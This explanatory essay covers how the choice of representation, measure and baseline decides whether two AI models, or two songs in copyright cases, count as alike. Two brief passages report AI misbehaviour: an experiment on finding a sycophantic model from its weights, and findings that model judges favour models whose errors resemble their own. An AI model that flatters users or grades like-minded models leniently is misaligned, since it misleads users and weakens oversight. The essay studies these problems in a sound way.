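# How the choice of representation changes conclusions about whether two model behaviours match

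## What is being compared when two models are said to behave alike?

People who build, rent, study or regulate AI models often need to know whether two of them behave alike. The two may be rival products, old and new versions of one product, or copies of one model that different companies run on their own machines. To compare their behaviour, someone must first record it as a text, a choice among answers, a set of probabilities, or the numbers inside the model while it was working. Such a record is called a *representation*. It keeps some features of the behaviour and discards others, so two models that match under one representation can differ under another.

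### How a model produces an answer

Most of the research concerns large language models, programs that continue a text. A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards. A prompt enters the model as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and transforms these lists through a stack of layers. These intermediate numbers, called *activations*, make up the model's *internal representation* of the prompt. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary (128,256 tokens in Meta's Llama 3). Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next.

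The software usually chooses each token by a random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

In practice, a model often gives several different outputs for the same prompt at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. He got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

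The cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes many users' requests as one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digits can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues the text from a different token. Thinking Machines obtained 1,000 identical texts with software that kept the order constant. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced similar differences to the number and version of the graphics processors. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

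Customers of a hosted model may be unable to turn off its randomness. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent short requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models through a commercial routing service. For 47 of them, requesting temperature 0 did not reduce the variety of the answers. Each reply is one draw from a distribution, so a comparison of one reply from each model may reflect only chance.

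### Levels of comparison

A researcher can record data at several points between a model's weights and its finished reply. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, add one more point.

| Level | What goes into the record | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The stored numbers themselves, with no prompt | The model's files |
| Activations | The numbers at a chosen layer while the model reads a given prompt | The files and a machine to run them |
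| Token probabilities | For instance, the chances of "Queens" and of "New" after "1918, in" | The files, or a service that reports probabilities |
| Exact text | The reply, character for character | Ordinary use |
| Extracted answer | The part of the reply that answers the question | Ordinary use and a rule for extraction |
| Meaning | What the reply asserts, whatever its wording | Ordinary use and a judge, human or machine |
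| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of questions that the model gets right | Ordinary use and an answer key |
| Sequence of actions | The order in which an agent searches, opens files or runs code | A log of the agent's steps |

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey more than 50 similarity measures in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* and divide them into comparisons of activations and comparisons of outputs. They rank output comparisons mainly by how much of the output they keep, from an overall score to the chosen answer to the probability of every possible answer.

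Comparing weights doesn't require any output from the models. In an experiment in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude, Anthropic's model, received the weights of two small models and had to determine which was sycophantic (told users what they want to hear) and where in the network the difference lay, without seeing any output from either. Comparing activations requires giving both models the same prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that runs one input through an original model and a further-trained version, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and has another model describe the difference in words. Such methods suit models of the same design. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) points out that weights and activations can't readily be compared when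 the architectures differ.

Outputs are easier to compare, but the result still depends on whether the comparison uses the models' chosen answers or their probabilities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models choosing between the same two options. One model assigns the options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and the other assigns them 0.51 and 0.49. The models choose different answers even though their probabilities are almost the same.

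Most people who ask whether two models agree are asking about meaning, which is awkward to record. A common substitute is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. Parikh tried an embedding-based measure on free-form answers in a pilot, and ernie-4.5 was the clearest outlier. On inspection, the distance came from the model's wordiness and formatting. When the models had to answer in one word, ernie-4.5 fell in the more conventional half of the panel.

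### The five parts of a comparison

At any of these levels, a verdict depends on five choices: the *inputs*, the *representation*, the *similarity measure*, the *null baseline*, and the *threshold*. The similarity measure is the rule that turns two represented things into a score. The null baseline is the score that unrelated or unchanged things would get by chance, and the threshold is the score at which the result counts as a match or a mismatch.

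The Feynman runs can go through all five. Suppose that an auditor holds one text with "Queens, New York" and one with "New York City", does not know that a single model wrote both, and wants to find out whether two services run the same model. The input is the prompt. As the representation, the auditor might keep the whole text, only the phrase that names the birthplace, or only the city. The measure can be the simplest there is: 1 if the two records are identical, 0 if they are not. The whole texts score 0 and so do the phrases. The cities score 1, because Queens is a borough of New York City. (A softer measure, the share of distinct words that the two phrases have in common, would give the phrases 2 out of 4, or 0.5.)

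The baseline is how often two runs of one unchanged model would score 0, which can be estimated from the experiment's counts. Even the most common text appeared only 78 times in 1,000, so fewer than 8% of pairs of runs are identical throughout, and a 0 for the whole text is normal. Two runs disagree on the phrases, however, in only about 1.6% of pairs (2 × 0.992 × 0.008). If the auditor's threshold is to raise an alarm at any result that an unchanged model would produce less than 5% of the time, the mismatch in phrases triggers an alarm, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the services run different models. With a threshold of 1%, there is no alarm. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the remedy is to collect more runs and more prompts.

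The choice of inputs can affect a comparison more than every choice made after it. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) tested how closely speech models' arrangement of vowels matches what the vowels' acoustics would predict, and how much better the models do than plain measurements of the sound spectrum. The models' advantage was 0.0545 on the paper's similarity scale, but two analysts who each drew five vowel categories at random would report advantages that differed by 0.146 on average. The size of the advantage depended on which categories were included, while their number had no measurable effect.

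The choice of measure can matter as much, even when the set of answers is fixed. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) tested whether the nearest neighbour of each of 48 model-language combinations was the same model in another language. Three measures gave 39, 30 and 25 matches, compared with 5 expected from random neighbours. All three results are above chance, but they would give someone trying to identify a model from its answers quite different levels of confidence.

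Baselines cause the most trouble, because raw agreement is often high for uninteresting reasons. Goel and colleagues note that two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Adding the 1% on which both are wrong gives an expected agreement of 82%. The usual correction is

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If two models are expected to agree on 82% of questions given their accuracy, and they actually agree on 90%, their corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. For two models with 50% accuracy, whose expected agreement is 50%, the same 90% would give 0.80.

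Even this baseline may be too low, since almost all models give certain wrong answers. Goel and colleagues' correction spreads a model's errors evenly over the wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead uses other models to estimate how often each question produces the same mistake. The same problem arises with questions that have no wrong answers. When Parikh asked for a tree, 95% of the replies were "oak", so two replies drawn at random from the pool would both be "oak" about nine times in ten.

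For agents, correcting for chance resemblance can change the conclusion. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) encodes each agent's work as a string over five symbols and measures how much of a model's way of working stays the same when the user switches language. The raw figure was 71–73%. But strings from different tasks also resembled one another, because five symbols allow little variation. Subtracting this chance resemblance, measured by shuffling the tasks, left only 15–18%.

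No single threshold for disagreement between models suits every task. Klabunde and colleagues observe that disagreement on 5% of inputs is small for a hard problem with many possible answers but large for an easy choice between two.

### Three claims behind one word

Saying that two models "match" can mean that they do the same thing, that they do it in the same way, or that one was derived from the other. Different people ask these questions, and a wrong answer harms them in different ways.

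Whether two models behave alike matters first to customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, note that companies hosting a model may store its weights at lower precision to save money, watermark its text or train it further, possibly without notice. They tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and the replies from 11 of them followed a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had released. A customer who misses such a change may be paying for a weaker model, and anyone who benchmarks the model through the service will attribute the score to the wrong model. False alarms also do harm, because an honest host is wrongly accused.

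The same question arises when one model checks another's work, where similarity is a hazard. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of others and found that each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. Anyone who wrongly concludes that two models are different may use one to supervise the other and miss the mistakes they share.

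The claim that two models work in the same way interests people who want to predict behaviour on untested inputs, and scientists who compare artificial networks with brain recordings. Similar outputs are weak evidence for this claim. Klabunde and colleagues explain that different activations can produce similar outputs, and that high agreement may only mean that the test inputs were easy. If the claim is wrong, researchers may apply a finding about one network to another where it does not hold.

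A developer who suspects a rival of copying its model, and a court deciding the case, need to know whether the two models have a common origin. A mistake could mean that an independent developer is wrongly accused or that a real copy goes undetected. Testing whether a service has changed its model involves comparing new replies with the ordinary variation in the old model's replies, but testing for copying requires a baseline of unrelated models. Most unrelated models will also say that Feynman was born in New York, so agreement on that fact is little evidence of copying.

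Parikh's survey illustrates how weak the evidence of kinship between models can be. Among 5,460 pairs of models, one test flagged 259 as unusually alike. A second test, which adjusted for how often each model avoids the most common answer, flagged 515. A third also adjusted for how far each model strays from the common answers, and flagged none. Parikh interprets the zero as a sign that 96 one-word questions provide too little evidence about any single pair. The pooled data support this, since 56 of 93 models had a relative as their nearest neighbour, compared with about 43 expected by chance.

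Courts have long heard claims that two songs share an origin. To compare the songs' notes, someone first has to write them down, which means deciding which voice carries the melody, whether a slide between two pitches counts as one note or two, and how to fit a loose rhythm into bars. Two musicologists who decide differently can produce different scores of the same recording, and those scores may differ in how much they have in common with the other song.

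## Why can a change of representation reverse the verdict?

Two performances of a Beethoven symphony can sound very different and still be performances of the same work, because both follow the same score. Nelson Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) uses this example to argue that similarity alone never settles whether two events are instances of the same thing. Someone must first decide which characteristics count. The score determines them for a symphony, and the theory being tested determines them for a repeated experiment. For everyday actions, they depend on people's purposes. Someone who is told "Do that again" after swatting a fly may have to ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the movement.

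Goodman compares "similar" with "to the left of", which means nothing until one says what the thing is to the left of. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination, so which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them. In another example, two glasses hold a colourless liquid and a third holds a bright red one, so the first two look most alike. But the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would pair the first with the third.

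Goodman adds that once we specify how two things are similar, the word "similar" is unnecessary. Saying that two things are similar in being red means only that both are red. By the same reasoning, we should replace "these two models behave alike" with a statement such as "both models name Paris in 80% of their replies", which anyone can check without a theory of similarity.

### Counting every property

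Counting all the properties that two things share doesn't remove the need to choose the respects in which to compare them, since the count is the same for every pair. Satosi Watanabe, who published a proof in the 1960s, called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

The question "What is the capital of France?" could get the replies "Paris", "It is Paris" or "Lyon". A predicate is anything that is true or false of each reply, and predicates that are true of the same replies count as one, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates. Every pair of replies shares exactly two of them, one that is true of all three replies and one that is true of only that pair. For example, only "Paris" and "It is Paris" name Paris, only "Paris" and "Lyon" are one word long, and only "It is Paris" and "Lyon" are something other than the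 single word "Paris".

The general proof takes the same steps. Among *n* distinct things there are 2^*n* predicates. A predicate that two given things share must include both of them, while each of the other *n* − 2 things may be in or out. That leaves 2^(*n*−2) shared predicates, whichever pair one picks. (Goodman gives the total as 2^*n* − 1 because he leaves out the predicate that is true of nothing.)

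Simple words are a poor guide to simple properties, so "is something other than the single word 'Paris'" cannot be dismissed as an unreal property just because its description is complicated. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, points out that "Czechoslovakian" means "Czech or Slovakian" and that "foreign" is the negation of "local". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the duckling as a case of the same relativity as Goodman's invented word "grue". "Grue" applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. All emeralds examined before that date are both green and grue, so the observations alone do not determine which word to use in predicting the next one.

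One pair can therefore be more alike than another only if some predicates count for more than others. Someone who extracts the answer from each reply counts "names Paris" and ignores "is one word long". A study of writing style might do the opposite.

### How people weight features

The psychologist Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, built such weights into a formula. He supposed that people faced with a task first compile a short list of relevant features for each object and then match the lists. If A and B are the features of objects *a* and *b*, his *contrast model* sets their similarity at

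S(*a*, *b*) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only *a* has, and B − A those that only *b* has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The weights θ, α and β are zero or more.

Nothing in the formula requires *a* to be as similar to *b* as *b* is to *a*. Subtracting one from the other gives

S(*a*, *b*) − S(*b*, *a*) = (α − β) [f(B − A) − f(A − B)].

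Tversky argued that people attend more to the thing they are describing than to what they compare it with, which makes α larger than β. An obscure object should then seem more like a prominent one than the reverse. When he asked 69 Israeli students which phrase they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and the average rating was higher when the more prominent country came second.

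The direction of a comparison also matters for text. Tversky's *ratio model* defines similarity as f(A ∩ B) / [f(A ∩ B) + α f(A − B) + β f(B − A)], where A and B are the two texts' feature sets and f measures a set of features. If the features are equally weighted words, α = β = 1 gives the share of distinct words that the texts have in common, which is 1/3 for "Paris" and "It is Paris". Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the share of the first text's words that also occur in the second, which is 1 from "Paris" to "It is Paris" and 1/3 in the other direction. The share of a suspected copy that comes from the original can therefore differ from the share of the original that the copy contains.

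The weights shift with the wording of the question. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar and another group which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, while 70% of the second group chose the two Germanys as the more different pair. Students knew a great deal about the two Germanys, so that pair had many common features and many distinctive ones. Tversky proposed that people give common features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference.

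Judgements of similarity also depend on the other options available. Tversky asked one group of students whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most like Austria, and 49% chose Sweden while 36% chose Hungary. When he replaced Poland with Norway for another group, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. With Norway in the list, students tended to group the two Scandinavian countries together and pair Austria with Hungary. If people judge which models are most like a target, adding another candidate might similarly change which of the others ranks first.

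Even if A is like B and B is like C, A may not be like C. Tversky gives an example based on William James, in which Jamaica is like Cuba in geography and Cuba was like Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not alike. Goodman describes three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red, where every two share a colour but no colour is common to all three. Similarly, every two of three models may share a behaviour even though no behaviour is common to all three.

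Weights taken from people's feature lists can predict similarity judgments fairly well. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of 12 vehicles and another 40 list each vehicle's features. Simple counts of common and distinctive features correlated with the ratings at 0.72. When he took into account how many people had listed each feature, the correlation rose to 0.87. He did not use the ratings to set these weights, so the improvement is evidence that some features count for more than others when people judge similarity.

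The contrast model still requires someone to list the features first. Tversky acknowledges this and warns that his assumptions may hold under one interpretation of the features and fail under another. *On the similarity of features* goes further and argues that people recognise features by judging similarity, so no one can define them beforehand and independently of context. Extracting answers from text raises the same difficulty, because a rule that counts "Queens" as an instance of "New York City" already depends on a judgment that the two are alike in the way that matters.

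### Where the weights could come from

Some philosophers hold that only certain predicates pick out real or natural properties, and that things resemble each other by sharing those properties. Blumson argues that several versions of this view fail because they leave either too many properties or too few. Excluding predicates that nothing satisfies still leaves too many, because it doesn't change how many predicates any two existing things share. Admitting only predicates that describe a thing completely leaves too few, because no two different things share any, so all pairs are equally unlike.

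David Armstrong's theory seems to lie between these extremes. It accepts "red and square" as a property if red and square are both properties and some object has both, but it never accepts an "or" of two properties. However, "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and square". Once "red and square" is a property, "red" becomes an "or" of two properties, and Armstrong's rule excludes it. Each thing ends up with a single property, and different things again share none. David Lewis took a short list of fundamental properties from physics, such as mass and charge, but everyday objects don't usually resemble each other in those respects, and two replies about Paris don't either.

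Blumson's solution is to keep all the predicates and weight them by naturalness or importance. He requires, for example, that "red and square" weigh at least as much as "red", and "red" at least as much as "red or square". Such rules exclude some absurd weightings but still allow many others.

The remaining candidate is the purpose of the comparison. Goodman thought importance too "volatile" to support the fixed distinctions that philosophers want, since it varies with every change of context and interest. This is a serious objection to using similarity as a basis for metaphysics, but a much less serious one for someone who has a definite question. The pilot's interest in weight doesn't change while the plane is being loaded, and a customer who needs correct answers can ignore differences in wording and say so. Goodman himself allows that similarity is clear enough when context confines it.

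A purpose may still involve several respects, and combining them is hard. Morreau, in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010), shows this by adapting a paradox about voting. Suppose a company wants to replace an old model with whichever of three candidates, A, B and C, behaves most like it. In accuracy, A is closest to the old model, then B, then C. In tone the order is B, C, A, and in what the models refuse to do it is C, A, B. A is closer than B in two of the three respects, B is closer than C in two, and C is closer than A in two, so counting respects does not identify a closest candidate.

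Morreau then applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that, under a few reasonable conditions, any rule for combining such rankings lets one respect determine the result. He doesn't think weighting the respects avoids this problem, because in his view more similarity in one respect does not generally make up for less in another. The company can still choose weights, for example by deciding that one wrong answer matters as much as ten changes of tone. The overall score then reflects that company's priorities, and another company with different priorities could rank the same candidates differently without either being wrong. The choice of weights makes no difference only when one candidate is closer in every respect.

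### What a coarser representation does to a difference

In comparisons of models, setting weights to zero usually means replacing each reply with a shorter record, such as the answer it gives. Each such replacement has *invariances*, which are the changes it ignores by design. An extracted answer, for example, is invariant to rewording. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the C an octave above it or the D next to it. Middle C is closer to the D by frequency, at about 262 vibrations per second compared with 294 for the D and 523 for the upper C. But the two Cs are identical in a representation that keeps only the names of the notes, because it is invariant to octave shifts.

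How much a difference between models can change under such a replacement is a mathematical question. Let model P reply "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It is Paris" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.2. Model Q gives the same three replies with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and model R with 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. A standard measure of the gap between two models is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

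TV(P, Q) = ½ (|0.5 − 0.1| + |0.3 − 0.7| + |0.2 − 0.2|) = 0.4

TV(P, R) = ½ (|0.5 − 0.45| + |0.3 − 0.25| + |0.2 − 0.30|) = 0.1

Compared as strings, then, Q is further from P than R is. If we keep only the city each reply names, P and Q both name Paris with probability 0.8, so the distance between them is 0. R names Paris with probability 0.7, so its distance from P is still 0.1. Judged by their answers, only R differs from P. If we keep only whether the reply is a single word, Q is again further from P than R is.

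| Representation | Distance from P to Q | Distance from P to R |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| City named | 0 | 0.1 |
| One word or more | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Neither coarser representation has increased a distance, and none ever could. The *data processing inequality* states that if *f* is a fixed rule that turns each reply into some other record, then

TV(*f*(P), *f*(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The proof uses the predicates of the ugly duckling theorem. Total variation distance equals the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any one predicate. The gap is largest for the predicate true of only the replies that P gives more often than Q. P's excess probability on these replies equals its shortfall on the others, so the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences. Three strings allow eight predicates. If the representation keeps only the city, four remain: "names Paris",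 "names Lyon", and the predicates true of everything and of nothing. The largest gap among these four cannot exceed the largest among all eight.

Merging strings shrinks the distance when their differences are in opposite directions and cancel. From P to Q, "Paris" loses 0.4 and "It is Paris" gains 0.4, so merging the two removes the whole difference. From P to R, both strings lose 0.05, so nothing cancels and the distance stays at 0.1. The ranking can reverse because the inequality limits each distance separately and does not fix their order.

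If two models truly differ in how often they name each city, their texts must differ too. If they name each city at the same rate, their texts may be identical or, as with P and Q, quite different. A match on the exact text guarantees a match on everything a fixed rule can extract from it. The inequality doesn't apply to two coarse representations, such as the city and the number of words, when neither is computed from the other.

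A difference in the coarse record can also be mislabelled. For example, Parikh's embeddings were meant to capture meaning, but they picked up ernie-4.5's wordiness.

Analysts must apply the same rule to both models. Suppose two analysts examine the same replies from P, and one counts "It is Paris" as "Paris" while the other discards it as unreadable. The first records 0.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Lyon. The second records 0.5 for Paris, 0.2 for Lyon and 0.3 for no answer. Their records are a distance of 0.3 apart, even though they describe the same model. Two transcribers who work on different songs can create a false difference in the same way. Random errors are less dangerous if they affect both models equally. If a judge mistakes one city for the other 10% of the time, whichever model wrote the reply, the measured distance between P and R falls from 0.1 to 0.08.

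The rule must also work on one reply at a time. Goel and colleagues' two models, which give two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 in opposite orders, are only 0.02 apart, but at temperature 0 the distance between their choices is 1. This does not contradict the inequality, because taking the most probable option operates on a whole distribution rather than on single replies drawn from it. It can therefore turn a tiny difference into a complete one.

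### Samples and normalised scores

The inequality concerns the models' true probabilities, but analysts have only samples. Suppose an old model always answers Paris, in one of 1,000 equally common wordings. A new model uses those wordings half the time and otherwise answers Lyon, also in one of 1,000 equally common wordings. The true distance between the models is 0.5 for both texts and answers. With 20 replies from each model, the two batches will usually share no text, so the observed distance between texts will be 1. But two batches from the old model would usually share no text either, so an observed distance of 1 is not evidence of a change.

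Comparing the answers is far more informative than comparing the full texts. The old model answers Paris all 20 times, while the new one answers Paris perhaps 10 times and Lyon 10 times. If someone shuffled these 40 answers and split them into two batches of 20, all ten Lyon answers would land in the same batch only about once in 2,300 shuffles. An analyst can therefore detect a difference in the answers but miss it in the full texts, even though the texts contain those answers. Kernel tests reduce this problem because they can treat partly matching texts as partly alike.

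The inequality also doesn't cover scores that analysts divide by a baseline or spread, because changing the representation changes the divisor too. For example, suppose two models each label 100 posts as harmless, borderline or harmful. They agree on 45 harmless posts and 45 borderline ones. They disagree on the other ten, with each model calling five posts harmful that the other calls borderline. Raw agreement is 90%. Given how often each model uses each label, they would agree on 45.5% of posts by chance, so the agreement corrected for chance is about 0.82.

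A platform that removes only harmful posts can merge "harmless" and "borderline". The models still agree on 90 posts, but each now uses one label 95% of the time. Chance agreement rises to 90.5%, and the corrected score falls to about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A platform that sends every borderline or harmful post to a human can merge those two labels instead, and the corrected score becomes 1. For similar reasons, a change of representation can raise or lower correlation and CKA (centred kernel alignment), a normalised score for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs.

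## How have disputed transcriptions shaped music copyright cases?

Judges in music copyright cases have had to rule on whether a singer's slides are part of the melody, and on whether a song is defined by its one-page score or by a famous recording.

Most of these disputes concern the copyright in a *composition*, meaning the notes and words, which is separate from the copyright in any recording. Copying part of a recording, known as sampling, may infringe both copyrights, while playing the tune afresh can infringe only the one in the composition. An expert who works from a recording has to decide which sounds belong to the composition and which the performers added.

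### What a plaintiff has to prove

In the United States, a plaintiff must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied protected parts of the song. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, observed in *Swirsky v. Carey* (2004) that direct evidence of copying is rare. Plaintiffs usually show instead that the defendant had *access* to the earlier song, meaning a reasonable chance to hear it, and that the two songs are alike. They must then show *substantial similarity* in the parts that the law protects.

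Courts therefore assess similarity twice, once as evidence of copying and once to decide whether the copying infringes. A small shared oddity may be good evidence of copying but too slight to infringe, and even a long shared passage may be one that anybody is free to use.

A songwriter who independently writes the same tune as another does not infringe, however closely the songs match. In a 2023 trial, heirs of a co-writer of Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" accused Ed Sheeran of copying it in "Thinking Out Loud". Sheeran played his guitar in court to argue that the similarities were coincidental and came from basic musical building blocks (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Ed Sheeran's Win Upheld in the Second Circuit*). The jury found that he had created the song independently.

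Defendants also search for *prior art*, or earlier works with the same feature. If many older songs contain it, both writers may have picked it up elsewhere, and the plaintiff probably can't own it anyway. Prior art serves as a null baseline because it indicates how much two unrelated songs would have in common.

The Ninth Circuit used to require less similarity when the defendant had more access to the plaintiff's song. This "inverse ratio rule" helped the plaintiffs in *Swirsky*, because Mariah Carey conceded a high degree of access for the purposes of her motion. In 2020 the court overruled the nearly forty-year-old precedent, as Evans (2021) describes. Access makes copying more likely, but it has no bearing on how much protected music the defendant took. The rule also made it easier for the owners of hits to sue, because almost everyone has access to a hit.

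Each side usually hires a *forensic musicologist*, who transcribes the disputed passages, lines them up, looks for similar material in earlier music and testifies about what the songs share.

### From the ear to the page

American courts once relied more on ordinary listeners. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, allowed experts to help show that copying had occurred. But it held that lay listeners should decide whether the defendant had taken too much.

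Thirty years later a New York judge, himself a composer, analysed George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" as strings of notes and found that Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine". Both songs repeat one short phrase, sol-mi-re, and then another, sol-la-do-la-do. Both also add the same grace note, a quick ornament, the second time sol-la-do-la-do occurs, which the judge thought significant.

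Yet not every version of Harrison's song had the grace note. Billy Preston recorded the song first, with the grace note, and someone then prepared a lead sheet (melody, words and chords) for the copyright application. Harrison left the note out when he recorded the song himself. The judge ruled that this made no legal difference because the song's origin was the same. He added that Harrison regarded his song as whatever he was singing at the moment, not as something written on paper.

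The Ninth Circuit now uses two tests for similarity. Under the *extrinsic test*, experts break the songs into elements and compare them by objective criteria. Under the *intrinsic test*, jurors decide whether an ordinary person would find the works similar in overall concept and feel. A plaintiff who fails the extrinsic test loses before any jury hears the songs, so the outcome depends heavily on how the expert transcribes them.

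### Which notes count

*Swirsky* concerned the choruses of Xscape's "One of Those Love Songs" (1998) and Carey's "Thank God I Found You" (1999). Neither song's writers had used sheet music, so the plaintiffs' expert, Robert Walser of the University of California, Los Angeles, transcribed both by ear. He made what musicians call a *reduction* of each. He left out the quick runs and slides that the singers added to the melody, because he considered them ornamental, and kept only the "basic, emphasized pitches and rhythms" of the bass lines.

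On the first beat of the chorus, Carey holds a D while Xscape sings the same D as two shorter notes. The two differ there in a list of every sung note but match in a list of the pitch on each beat. Similarly, Walser conceded that the notes in the third measures differed but argued that both measures stressed a C over an A in the bass and then moved to a D over a bass D.

The district judge compared the full transcriptions measure by measure, found the melodies different and ruled for Carey without a trial. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It acknowledged that 2-2-2-2-2-2-1-2-1-3 and 2-2-4-3-2-3 plainly differ, but reasoned that such strings omit the harmony, rhythm, tempo and key, and that a musician could play one of them in several ways that sound nothing alike. The court also approved of removing ornaments from the transcriptions, because the plaintiffs owned the composition and not the singers'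 performances.

Before *Swirsky*, courts often dismissed such cases early and rejected the musicologist's opinion, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *9th Circuit's Acceptance of 'Melodic Reduction' May Change Music Infringement Litigation* (2004). The law firm Proskauer objected that choosing which notes matter is inherently subjective and so has no place in an objective test. It pointed out that Walser's opinion had already failed in a case involving the band ZZ Top. In a law review note on *Swirsky*, Rosenberg went further, arguing that nobody can analyse the objective parts of music separately from the subjective ones.

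Proskauer is right that making a reduction involves judgment, but so did making the district judge's list of notes, which left out the chords. A more serious problem is that a reduction, like any coarser representation, tends to make two songs look more alike. Interpreting the remaining similarity requires knowing how many unrelated R&B choruses reduce to the same outline, and the Ninth Circuit did not require such a count.

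Whether to keep ornaments in a transcription also depends on the legal question. An unusual ornament in the same place in two songs is useful evidence of copying, even if it is irrelevant to whether the defendant took a substantial part of the composition. Walser's rule might well have removed the grace note that helped connect Harrison's song with the Chiffons'.

The choice of features could change which song was the closest match. Walser admitted that the first measure of the plaintiffs' chorus was closer in pitch sequence to "For He's a Jolly Good Fellow" than to Carey's song. The district judge concluded that the measure was too commonplace to protect. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the folk song has a different metre, different chords and a different genre, and that two songs are too few to make a measure commonplace.

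Walser's transcription got the plaintiffs past the extrinsic test, but whether Carey had copied anything remained a question for a jury.

### Which document is the work

In the Ninth Circuit case *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the trust that owns "Taurus", by Randy Wolfe of the band Spirit, claimed that Led Zeppelin had copied the song in the opening of "Stairway to Heaven". "Taurus" was registered in 1967 with a *deposit copy*, the written score filed with the Copyright Office, which was a single page according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman. The trust wanted to play the jury Spirit's recordings, which preserved details of the performance that the score left out, but the trial judge refused.

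Eleven appeals judges upheld the refusal. Loeb & Loeb's *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020) summarises their reasoning, which rested on the Copyright Act of 1909. That act did not protect sound recordings, and the owner of an unpublished composition could register it only by depositing a copy. The deposit copy therefore "defines the four corners" of the copyright. The act governs songs from before 1978, and later law lets songwriters deposit a recording instead.

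The trust also wanted to use the recordings to prove access. Frankfurt Kurnit's *R.I.P. Inverse Ratio Rule* (2020) reports that the jurors found access without them but still decided that the songs were not substantially similar. The deposit copy clearly determined what the jury compared, but it is harder to know whether it determined the verdict. Brian McBrearty, a forensic musicologist who followed the case, concluded that "Stairway" does not plagiarise "Taurus" despite the similarity, according to Musicologize's *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*. The shared features included a descending chromatic line, which composers had used for centuries.

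The Second Circuit applied the same rule in 2024, in a separate suit over "Let's Get It On". The plaintiff, Structured Asset Sales, owned part of co-writer Ed Townsend's share of the song. It wanted to rely on the bass line and drums of Gaye's recording, but the deposit copy contained neither. Its claim therefore rested mainly on a four-chord sequence and the syncopated rhythm at which the chords change.

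Even the chords could be written in more than one way. "Let's Get It On" uses the progression I–iii–IV–V, where the Roman numerals give each chord's position in the scale. "Thinking Out Loud" mostly has a I chord with its third in the bass where Gaye's song has iii. The chord symbols therefore differ in one place out of four, but the chords' lowest notes are 1-3-4-5 in both songs.

The Second Circuit held that the progression was too common to protect, even in combination with the syncopated rhythm, so it did not need to choose between these descriptions. The plaintiff lost part of its case because of the deposit copy and the rest because of prior art.

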